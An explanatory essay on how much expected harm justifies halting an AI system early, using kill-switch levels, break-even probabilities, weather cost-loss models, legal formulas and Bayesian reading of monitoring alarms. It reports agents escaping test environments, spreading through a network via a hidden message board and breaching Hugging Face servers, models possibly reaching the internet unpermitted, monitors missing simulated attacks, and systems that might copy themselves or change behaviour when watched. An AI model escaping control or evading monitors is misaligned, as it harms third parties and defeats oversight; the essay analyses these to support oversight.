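# How much expected harm justifies shutting down an AI system before the harm happens

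## What does it mean to halt an AI system before it does harm?

An AI kill switch is any means of quickly stopping an AI system or cutting off access to it, whoever controls it. Using one is a halt, whether it lasts an hour or is permanent. The idea comes from machinery. Factory machines, escalators and amusement rides have emergency stops, and the operators of a nuclear reactor can shut it down within seconds. Engineers design these devices to act fast even if the sudden stop damages the equipment, because a broken machine matters less than an injured person. A halt therefore has drawbacks even when it goes as planned, and somebody has to judge whether the danger justifies them.

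Judging whether to halt an AI system is fairly easy after an accident, but much harder when nothing has gone wrong yet and the people deciding have only a test result, some odd behaviour or a forecast to go on. An early halt is one made before the feared harm has happened.

The question of when to order a shutdown became pressing in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Days later, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act (TechTarget, *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*). A US order in June had already led to a worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026). By September, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that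 AI would someday destroy humanity, according to a poll cited in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026).

### From one blocked action to a whole data centre

In a factory, one switch can stop every machine. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI as saying that such a switch for AI is "more of an aspiration than a reality". Instead, different parties control separate switches that stop different amounts of activity.

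*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 brief by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides kill switches into levels of intervention, from the hardware and physical infrastructure that an AI system runs on to the software and communications networks through which it acts. The owner of each level is whoever has the technical control to carry out a shutdown, which may not be the company that built the AI system. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. On the network, an engineer can temporarily block a single internet address or cut the connections between many. In the physical infrastructure, an operator can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Unplugging hardware may therefore affect far fewer people than a software command that closes a popular model to all its users.

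Companies already use the narrow end of this range. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspect ones. When the classifier flags an attempt to break out of a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, MuleSoft, a Salesforce business, sells a tool that lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. A developer can also disable one capability, such as a chatbot's ability to run programs, and leave the chatbot able to answer questions. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) includes disabling a capability as a measure.

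At the broad end, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, set out a ladder of responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control:

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks or revoke its passwords, voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The system holds accounts that no human knows about |
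| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | One overlooked connection is enough to defeat it |
| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

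A graduated response is a series of steps from slowing an AI system to shutting it down, and the level of risk should determine which step to take. Colgan and colleagues put cutting the power last in their version because they judge it the least precise and costliest step. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive mechanism that will stop the incident. Blocking an address or an account may be enough for a malicious customer of a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broad measures at once. The steps differ so much that no single threshold of expected harm applies to every kind of halt. Evidence that is ample for suspending one account may be far too weak for cutting power to a data centre that also serves a hospital.

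### What prompts a halt

People halt an AI system because it has already caused harm, because they have seen it behave dangerously, or because they predict that it will cause harm.

In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the halt came after the damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then, the halt could only prevent another break-in.

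California's order against Waymo, the driverless-car company, was based on observed manoeuvres that could plausibly end in a crash. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. It was one of several such entries, and a widely shared video also showed a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo went further and withdrew from freeways in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

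The clearest case of a halt based on an estimate is Astra, a model that OpenAI had not yet released when it paused some of the work on it in August 2026. OpenAI's internal rules, its Preparedness Framework, define a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, based on early tests and expert opinion, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that it was pausing internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI acted because Astra might have this level of ability, and even a model that had it would not necessarily carry out an attack.

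Feldgoise and colleagues define kill switches by their use against an ongoing harmful or unwanted event. That definition covers the response to Hugging Face and can be stretched to cover the Waymo order, but it doesn't cover the pause on Astra. Most of the difficulty lies in cases like the pause on Astra, because the weaker the link between the evidence and the harm, the more the decision depends on someone's estimate.

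The boundaries also shift with what people know. On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began to review transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, found some in which its model Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. Staff acted before they had established what the suspicious behaviour had led to. By Anthropic's own account, though, the earliest incident dated to April, about three months before the halt.

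### Putting a number on the danger

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the harms that might occur:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + …

Each h is the size of one harm, in dollars or lives, and each p is the chance of that harm over a period such as a year.

A hypothetical insurer's AI system settles 2 million claims a year, and each claim has a 1 in 100 chance of an error that costs a customer $500. The expected harm is 2,000,000 × 0.01 × $500, or $10 million a year. Another hypothetical AI system helps run a national payment network. Each year, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure that would cost $100 billion. Its expected harm is 0.0001 × $100 billion, which is also $10 million a year.

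Someone who cares only about the average harm would treat the two alike. This position has some merit, because a government that oversees many unrelated risks will, over enough years, bear roughly their average cost. If it pays more to prevent a dollar of rare harm than a dollar of common harm, it prevents less harm for its money.

Most people would still worry more about the payment network, partly because the larger number is frightening, but also because its loss would be harder to recover from. The insurer's losses barely vary from year to year. If the errors are independent, the total will be within about $140,000 of $10 million in nineteen years out of twenty, so the insurer can set the money aside, refund its customers and carry on. The payment network costs nothing in almost every year, but a failure would cost more than its operator could probably repay. A company or a country may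 not recover from that failure, so the average loss over ten thousand years is little comfort.

An auditor can check the insurer's error rate against a few weeks of claims, but nobody can check the payment network's 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster that way. If the true annual chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be $100 million a year. Ten years without a disaster would then be about 99% likely, compared with 99.9% if the original figure was right, so a quiet decade hardly helps to choose between them. The insurer can also wait for errors to appear and then halt the system to fix it, whereas the payment network's first visible error may be the $100 billion one. An early halt is most valuable against this kind of harm, but the probability estimate is also least reliable there.

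### Thresholds and the two ways to be wrong

A threshold is the level of expected harm, or of evidence for it, at which someone may or must halt the system. Both invented systems would be halted under a threshold of $5 million a year, but not under one of $20 million. Frazier writes that it remains "dangerously unclear" when a kill switch is justified for real AI systems.

Thresholds based on evidence are easier to write down. OpenAI adopted one for its own research after the Hugging Face breach. When its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is mistaken.

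Any threshold can produce a false alarm (halting a system that would have done no harm) or a miss (failing to halt a system that then does harm).

| | Harm would follow | No harm would follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | Harm prevented, if the halt works in time | False alarm |
| **Carry on** | Miss | Normal operation |

On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, and the Hugging Face breach followed in July. It is hard to know whether a halt that day would have prevented the breach, but Axios reported that OpenAI conceded some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A month before the alert, another team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet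 without permission. That earlier episode looks like a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but, as far as anyone has reported, did not.

In June, people saw the signs and misjudged them, but misses also happen when nobody sees anything. According to Axios' survey of kill switches, when Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks in ten trials, the monitoring never caught half of them and caught only eight every time. A lower threshold helps little against an attack that triggers no alert. When there is an alert, a lower threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and only better evidence can reduce both.

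Whether a needless halt or a failure to halt seems worse to a person or organisation depends on what they stand to lose from each. If the system had been halted on 27 June, OpenAI would have lost some testing time. Failing to halt it put Hugging Face's servers at risk, and Hugging Face had no part in the decision.

### Why an early halt is a bet

Whoever orders an early halt has to rely on probabilities, because nobody can yet tell which column of the table applies. As Nitzberg pointed out to Hall, people may have to decide before they have all the information. The losses begin immediately, as users lose a service or researchers lose time. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" from its new security requirements, and it also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The halt prevents harm only if the harm would otherwise have happened.

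If a regulator shuts down the payment network discussed earlier for a year because of its 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the shutdown will be a false alarm 9,999 times out of 10,000. The decision may still be sound, just as buying fire insurance isn't a mistake if the house doesn't burn down. It may also be a poor decision, if a year without the network does more harm than the protection is worth. The absence of a disaster doesn't show whether the shutdown was justified.

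Leaving an AI system running is also a gamble, because it brings benefits every day but risks a loss that may never happen. That makes waiting attractive, particularly to a company whose rivals keep working. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that the incentives do not favour using a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown carries competitive and operational costs.

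A narrow or temporary halt sacrifices less than a broad or permanent one. After its first broad stop, OpenAI examined its research workloads one by one and let some resume under new controls, so the pause also gave it time to gather evidence. Gathering evidence first, while the system keeps running, avoids a needless halt, but the harm may happen in the meantime. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI believes its present monitoring would have paged the security team a little more than a day before the breach, which would have left little time to gather evidence.

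## How likely must harm be before a halt is worth its cost?

A person deciding whether to halt an AI system can compare the average loss from continuing with the average loss from halting. Continuing causes no loss if the feared harm never happens, and the full loss if it does. Halting causes some loss either way, and it may not prevent all of the loss from the harm. The break-even probability is the probability of harm at which the two averages are equal. If harm is more likely than that, halting causes less loss on average.

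### Working out the break-even probability

Let p be the probability that harm follows if the system keeps running, L the loss from that harm, C the cost of halting and e the share of the loss that a halt averts. Carrying on has an expected cost of pL. Whoever halts pays C for certain and, with probability p, still suffers the part of the loss that the halt comes too late to avert. Halting is therefore cheaper when

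C + p(1 − e)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < p × e × L, which gives a break-even probability, p*, of

p* = C / (eL)

In a hypothetical case, thousands of businesses use an AI model that may have given an attacker a way into their networks. Engineers can close the hole by taking the model offline for ten days, which would cost $50 million a day in lost service, or $500 million in total. The attack would cost $20 billion. A halt would prevent only 80% of that loss, because the attacker may already be inside some of the networks.

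| | Attack would follow | No attack would follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt for ten days** | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| **Carry on** | $20 billion | $0 |

The break-even probability is $500 million divided by $16 billion, or about 3.1%. If the chance of an attack is 4%, halting costs $660 million on average and carrying on costs $800 million. If the chance is 2%, halting costs $580 million and carrying on costs $400 million.

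A threshold of 3.1% is about 1 in 32. Someone who always halted the system at that probability would, on average, do so 31 times unnecessarily for each attack they prevented. They would still break even if the attack would have been as bad as feared.

### Partial halts, weak halts and risky substitutes

The threshold moves a good deal when the halt itself changes.

| Version of the halt | Cost | Share of loss averted | Break-even probability |
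|---|---|---|---|
| Full ten-day halt, as above | $500 million | 80% | 3.1% |
| Disable one capability for ten days | $100 million | 50% | 1.0% |
| Full halt after copies of the model have spread | $500 million | 20% | 12.5% |
| Full halt, but users switch to a risky substitute | $700 million | 80% | 4.4% |

Disabling one capability, a partial halt, is worthwhile at a 1% chance of attack because it prevents half the loss for a fifth of the cost of a full halt. A full halt costs another $400 million and prevents another 30% of the loss, or $6 billion, so the extra step is worthwhile only if the chance of attack is above about 6.7%. At 4%, the full halt is better than doing nothing, but the partial halt is better still, with an average cost of $500 million including the losses it fails to prevent. Anyone who compares only a full halt with doing nothing will therefore shut down too much at that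 probability.

A halt that would prevent little of the harm needs much stronger evidence to justify it. If copies of the model already run on machines its developer doesn't control, switching off the official version may avert only a fifth of the loss, which would raise the break-even probability to 12.5%. If it averted less than 2.5% of the loss, the halt would cost the company more than it saved even if the attack were certain.

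The substitute matters because people rarely stop working when a system goes offline. They go back to an older program, do the job by hand or move to a rival model with weaker safeguards. The expected harm from this switch, $200 million in the table, belongs in the cost of halting. For the same reason, L should include only the harm the system adds beyond what would happen without it. If the attacker could do a quarter of the damage with another tool, L falls to $15 billion and the break-even probability rises to about 4.2%.

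### The same rule in weather forecasting

Meteorologists use a simpler form of this calculation, called the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, credits a 1952 paper by Thompson. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, by Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), takes its basic version from one Murphy published in 1969.

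In the standard example, a road authority can pay C to grit a road, or leave it untreated and lose L if ice forms. The model assumes gritting is fully effective (e = 1), so the authority should grit whenever the probability of ice exceeds C/L.

Richardson collects this ratio from several studies of real decisions. It is 0.03 for raisin growers drying their crop in the open, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel, and 0.125 for winter gritting. A raisin grower who acts on a 3% chance of rain has almost the same threshold as the company with the compromised model, and will also nearly always find that the precaution was unnecessary.

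These thresholds differ enough that a plain yes-or-no forecast suits few users. Richardson tested yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead for the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. Forecasts that stated a probability helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at a threshold that suited their own ratio. An AI monitor that reports only "alert" or "no alert" has the same drawback as a yes-or-no forecast, since whoever set its sensitivity has already chosen a threshold, perhaps with a less disruptive kind of halt in mind.

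Two of the model's assumptions are harder to accept for AI. The first is that the probabilities are right on average. Weather forecasters can get close to this by comparing old forecasts with what happened and correcting the errors, but developers have no such record of AI catastrophes, so estimating p is a separate problem. The second is that people care only about their average expense over many decisions. Richardson points out that one can relax this assumption by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person deciding. If every dollar of the attack's damage matters twice as much as a dollar of lost service, perhaps because some victims would go bankrupt, the break-even probability halves to about 1.6%.

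### The formulas of Hand and Posner

American judges arrived at similar arithmetic while dealing with barges and surgical staplers.

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, ran into a tanker's propeller and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. He held that an owner is liable for skipping a precaution if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the injury it would cause. This is the break-even rule with B in place of C. The formula omits e, but Hand considered it when he asked what the attendant could have prevented. He saw no reason to think the attendant could have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because the crew checking the ropes would have ignored him. But if the attendant had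 been aboard, he would have found the leak and called two nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat. Hand therefore reduced only the damages the owner could recover for the sinking.

Hand also declined to set a general rule for when an attendant may go ashore. The danger is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and he wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The danger from an AI system also depends on its circumstances. The same model may be safe enough to leave running in a sealed test but too dangerous to leave running with access to the internet.

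Hand was assigning blame after an accident. A judge who grants a preliminary injunction is closer to someone ordering an early halt, because the injunction makes a party stop (or resume) something before a trial has settled who is right. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, proposed that a judge should grant one only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Under the formula, a judge should grant a preliminary injunction when P, the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, is greater than the break-even probability, Hd / (Hp + Hd). Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. To get an injunction, a plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning must therefore stand to lose more than one and a half times as much as the defendant.

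The cost-loss model counts the cost of a halt, C, whether or not an attack was coming. Posner's formula counts the defendant's harm only when the injunction was a mistake, presumably because a defendant in the wrong had no right to carry on. With $16 billion on one side and $500 million on the other, the difference is trivial, and his threshold is 3.0%. The difference grows as halts become more expensive. If a halt costs half as much as the loss it would avert, the break-even probability is 50% in the cost-loss model and 33% under Posner's formula. P also changes from the chance of harm to the chance that the plaintiff has the law on its side, so a regulator might be nearly sure that an AI system is dangerous and still doubt that it has the legal power to stop the system.

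Posner wrote that the formula was "not offered as a new legal standard" and that judges usually cannot quantify what goes into it. In the case before him, for example, a maker of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor. Estimates of the distributor's unsold stock ran from $10 million to almost $30 million, and nobody had tried to calculate the loss itself. In *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, his colleague Will noted that the same court had since reaffirmed the traditional tests for an injunction, and objected that the earlier opinions had created something new while claiming only to review the law.

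The requirement that harm be irreparable is useful for AI even without the algebra. Posner looked for harm that a later payment could not put right. The distributor's loss qualified mainly because the stapler company was insolvent and could not have paid damages. In return for the injunction, the distributor had to post a $5 million bond, from which the stapler company could claim if the order proved wrong. A government that halted an AI system could compensate the system's users in much the same way. Taxpayers would bear the cost, but the people who lost the service would have less reason to oppose a cautious threshold.

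### Halting now or waiting for evidence

The break-even formula treats the decision as a single choice made now, on today's evidence, but often an investigation is already under way. Suppose the chance of a real threat from the compromised model is 4%, just above the threshold, and engineers can determine in five days whether the threat is real. They could halt the model while they investigate, at a cost of $250 million, or leave it running and risk an attack in the meantime.

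Suppose a real attacker has a 2% chance of striking on any given day. The chance of a strike within five days is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Keeping the model running therefore adds an expected loss of 0.04 × 0.096 × $16 billion, or about $61 million. That is about a quarter of what the five-day halt would cost, so it is better to keep the model running while waiting for the answer. If the daily chance is 10%, a real attacker would strike within five days 41% of the time. The expected loss rises to about $262 million, which is slightly more than the cost of the halt, so halting is better.

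The next table adds the cost of whatever the company does after the investigation. It leaves out the $160 million of expected harm that no halt could prevent, and is based on the assumption that a real threat would eventually cause harm if nobody dealt with it.

| Plan | Expected cost at 2% a day | Expected cost at 10% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Never halt | $640 million | $640 million |
| Halt for ten days at once, without investigating | $500 million | $500 million |
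| Halt while investigating, then for ten more days if the threat is real | $270 million | $270 million |
| Run on while investigating, then halt for ten days if the threat is real | $80 million | $274 million |

The one-off rule compares only the top two rows. It correctly ranks an immediate ten-day halt above never halting, but it leads the company to spend $500 million when $80 million would have been enough. Because better evidence is due within the week, 3.1% is the wrong threshold for halting today. With a 2% daily chance of attack, a halt during the investigation is worth its cost only if the threat is more than about 16% likely to be real.

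Jewson and colleagues worked out the general version of this problem. In their example, an organiser can cancel a Saturday event cheaply on Thursday or pay more to cancel on Friday, when the forecast will be more accurate. On Thursday, the organiser has to estimate the probability that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make cancelling worthwhile, and the probability that the weather will be bad even if Friday's forecast is good enough to go ahead.

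Suppose cancelling costs the organiser $10,000 on Thursday or $15,000 on Friday, and bad weather on the day costs $100,000. On Thursday the chance of bad weather is 18%, which is above the one-off threshold of 10%. Waiting is still cheaper on average if there is a 25% chance that Friday's forecast will prompt a cancellation, and only a 4% chance of bad weather if it doesn't. The average cost of waiting is then 0.25 × $15,000 + 0.75 × 0.04 × $100,000, or $6,750, compared with $10,000 for cancelling on Thursday. In tests on a long run of artificial forecasts, Jewson and colleagues found that this method led to better decisions than three simpler ones.

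Evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision, but it needn't be conclusive. If the five-day investigation detected 90% of real threats but also flagged 10% of harmless cases, a positive finding would raise the probability of a real threat to about 25%, and a clean one would lower it to about 0.4%. These fall on opposite sides of the 3.1% threshold, so the company's decision would depend on the result. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) adds the cost of every protective action, needed or not, to the losses from ice that the forecast missed. By the same accounting, at a 2% daily chance of attack, waiting for the imperfect investigation costs about $184 million, which is more than twice the cost of waiting for a perfect one but still far below $500 million.

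These figures understate the expected cost of waiting if the kill switch becomes less effective in the meantime. Suppose the attacker spends the five days spreading to more networks, so that a later halt would avert only 40% of the loss instead of 80%. That adds about $289 million to the expected cost of waiting, even at a 2% daily chance of a strike, and makes halting during the investigation the cheaper plan. The same problem arises with an AI system that could copy itself elsewhere, or that might notice the investigation and change its behaviour. Anyone deciding whether to wait therefore has to consider how quickly a halt is becoming less effective, as well as how soon the harm might come.

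Investigations also overrun. If the five days turn into thirty, the expected loss from keeping the system running rises to about $291 million at a 2% daily chance of harm. At 10% it reaches $613 million, more than the cost of the ten-day halt the company was trying to avoid. A deadline helps, particularly if the system stops automatically when the deadline passes. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts works roughly this way.

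### Harm that nobody can undo

Waiting for evidence is of little use if the decision can't be changed when the evidence arrives. A company can restart a model it has halted, but it can't recall files that a thief has copied. Economists first studied this difference in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when no one yet knows how much people will value it in its wild state. Development can't be undone, while a preserved area can still be developed later. They showed that preservation therefore has an extra value, beyond the ordinary comparison of benefits, because it lets people act on what they learn, and that this is true even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

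They called this extra amount quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn. All three are present when an AI company considers publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Publication is irreversible because anyone can copy the weights and no kill switch will work on the copies.

Suppose that publishing a model would bring $50 million in benefits, but there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, in which case publishing it would cause $400 million of harm. The expected harm is $40 million, so publishing immediately has an expected net benefit of $10 million and passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Three months of testing would show whether the model has the dangerous ability, but the delay would reduce the benefits by $5 million. The company would then publish only if the model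 was safe, for an expected net benefit of 0.9 × $45 million, or $40.5 million, which is about four times that of publishing immediately.

Economists measure this advantage in two ways, which Traeger (2014) distinguishes in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Quasi-option value is what the learning adds for someone who has already decided to delay. A company that delayed and then published without looking at the tests would gain $5 million, so the quasi-option value here is $35.5 million. The option value familiar from finance is the net gain from keeping the choice open rather than publishing at once, here $30.5 million. The larger figure leaves out part of the cost of waiting, so it makes delay look better than it is.

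Irreversibility often favours a temporary halt, because people can restart the model later but can't undo a catastrophe. But keeping that choice open costs $50 million a day in the earlier example, and if an attack is unlikely to come before the investigation ends, leaving the model running preserves the choice almost as well. Some halts also do irreversible damage. If stopping the model destroyed $1 billion of research that nobody could repeat, the halt would cost $1.5 billion and the break-even probability would be 9.4%. A halt can also cut off evidence, since engineers can study stored records while a model is off, but some faults appear only in use. If it does, people are safe during the halt but learn nothing new, and they will face the same decision when it ends.

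### When nobody knows the probability

Uncertainty about p doesn't always prevent a decision. If one expert puts the chance of an attack at 0.5% and another at 10%, and both seem equally credible, the average is 5.25%. For a single decision with no more evidence coming, only that average matters, and it is above 3.1%. The decision is harder when nobody can say how much weight either expert deserves. Economists often reserve "risk" for situations with known probabilities and "uncertainty" for situations without them.

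One response is to ignore probabilities and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome of halting is $4.5 billion and the worst outcome of carrying on is $20 billion, so this rule requires a halt. A related rule minimises regret, meaning the most someone could lose by picking the wrong action. A needless halt wastes $500 million, while carrying on when the harm occurs costs $15.5 billion more than halting would have, so this rule also requires a halt.

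These rules are attractive when the probabilities are guesswork, since they keep an optimistic guess from deciding the outcome. But they would require the same halt even if the chance of an attack were one in a million, and the company would then spend $500 million to prevent $16,000 of expected harm. They also depend heavily on which disasters people think to list. If someone adds the possibility that the halt disables software in hospitals and causes $25 billion of harm, both rules favor carrying on instead, however unlikely that possibility is.

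Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, made a broader version of this objection. In its strong form, the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and requires regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. Sunstein argued that this gives no guidance, because regulating and failing to regulate both create risks. He called the principle "literally paralyzing" because it forbids every available choice. For example, halting an AI system that helps doctors detect cancer might protect patients from its errors but leave some tumours undiscovered, so the halt can't be proven safe either.

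Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, later defended a narrower rule, that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst outcomes when they are catastrophic. He gave three grounds for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes decision-makers face uncertainty, with no probabilities to work from. Only the third ground departs from the break-even formula. The other two are reasons to think that people will apply the formula badly, by underestimating pL or giving too much weight to C, and a careful decision-maker could correct for both without changing the formula.

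Sunstein has also compared precaution to insurance, which suggests a limit on how much to spend on it. People buy insurance knowing that the premium exceeds their average loss. If the chance of an attack were 2%, the ten-day halt would cost $500 million and avert $320 million of expected harm, a premium 56% above the average loss. A government might reasonably pay that to remove most of the risk of a $20 billion disaster. If the chance were one in a thousand, the halt would cost about 31 times the expected harm it averted, and few people would buy insurance at that price.

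The narrower principle still gives no clear answer when shutting a system down and leaving it running could both be catastrophic, as they could if an AI system controlled part of an electricity grid. Worst-case reasoning then favors neither choice, so the decision has to rest on which disaster is likelier, however rough the estimate. The break-even formula shows how rough it can be. For the payment network described earlier, the yearly chance of failure might have been 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. If closing the network for a year would cost the economy $50 billion, its $100 billion failure would have to be at least 50% likely to justify that, which is far above both estimates. A $5 million inspection that was certain to find the fault would pay for itself at 1 in 20,000, so either estimate would justify it.

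## How can harm that has not happened be estimated?

The break-even formula requires a probability of harm. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so someone deciding whether to halt an AI system has to start from events that fell short of harm and estimate how often such events lead to it.

### Signs that come before harm

| Sign | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Which defences failed in practice and which held | Someone has to notice it and report it |
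| Test result | What a system can do under controlled conditions | The system may behave differently in use |
| Report of a bypassed safeguard | That a determined user can get past a protection | A lack of reports may mean that nobody looked |
| Monitoring alert | Suspicious activity while it is going on | Most alerts may be false, and a real attack may trigger none |
| Misuse attempt | That somebody wants to do harm, and how far they got | Developers know only about the attempts they detect |

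A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which outsiders report security flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. A company may therefore have no jailbreak reports because its model is robust or because researchers had nowhere to send them.

Misuse attempts are better evidence of intent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. Its investigators try to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of the attacks, which is the kind of added harm used in the break-even formula. Only one of the cases involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This is only mildly reassuring,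 because Fable 5 went on general release in June 2026 and was offline for almost three weeks soon afterwards, and because the company chose the cases for being notable or new.

Monitoring may also be getting less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### How far an alarm should move an estimate

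Bayes' theorem is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that an attacker has compromised a model, and then their monitoring tool raises an alarm. The tool raises an alarm for 90% of compromised models, but also for 5% of uncompromised ones.

Out of 10,000 models in this position, 100 would be compromised, and 90 of those would set off the alarm. So would 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are real:

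(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.154

The chance that the model is compromised is therefore about 15%, even though the alarm detects 90% of compromised models. Sound models are so much more common than compromised ones that even a small error rate makes most alarms false.

Odds are often easier to work with. The alarm is 18 times as likely to go off for a compromised model as for an uncompromised one (0.90 / 0.05), so it multiplies the odds by 18, from 1 to 99 up to 18 to 99. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. If the alarm had not gone off, the chance that the model was compromised would have dropped from 1% to about 0.1%.

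Whether 15% is enough depends on the halt. In the earlier example of a compromised model, a ten-day halt broke even at a probability of 3.1%, so this alarm would easily justify one if no better evidence were expected. But with an investigation due to finish in five days and a 2% daily chance of attack, halting until it finished required a probability of about 16%, slightly more than this alarm gives.

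The starting estimate, or prior, matters as much as the alarm. Anyone who had put the chance at 1 in 560 or more beforehand would now put it above 3.1%. An engineer who had put it at 1 in 10,000 would now put it at 0.2%, and could refuse to halt the system while fully agreeing about the alarm's quality. More evidence narrows such disagreements. A second, independent alarm would raise the first estimate from 15% to 77% and the sceptical engineer's to 3.1%. But alarms are often not independent. Two monitors built on the same AI model may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second alarm adds little.

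*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a monitor in which Claude assesses the safety of the conversation after each response. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier ranked as high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were potentially harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of the flags would be correct. If 1 in 100 were potentially harmful, about 44% of the flags would be correct.

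Those rates measure agreement with another classifier, and nobody knows how often either classifier is right about actual harm. A harmful conversation that both classify as harmless isn't counted as a miss.

### When there is enough evidence to act

Evidence usually arrives a piece at a time, and someone has to decide when to stop collecting it. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald devised a rule for this, the sequential probability ratio test, which inspectors used on military supplies. After each observation, the tester multiplies together all the likelihood ratios so far and compares the result with two limits:

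halt if the ratio reaches (1 − β) / α

clear the system if it falls to β / (1 − α)

Here α is the acceptable chance of halting a harmless system, and β is the acceptable chance of clearing a dangerous one. Testing continues while the result is between the limits.

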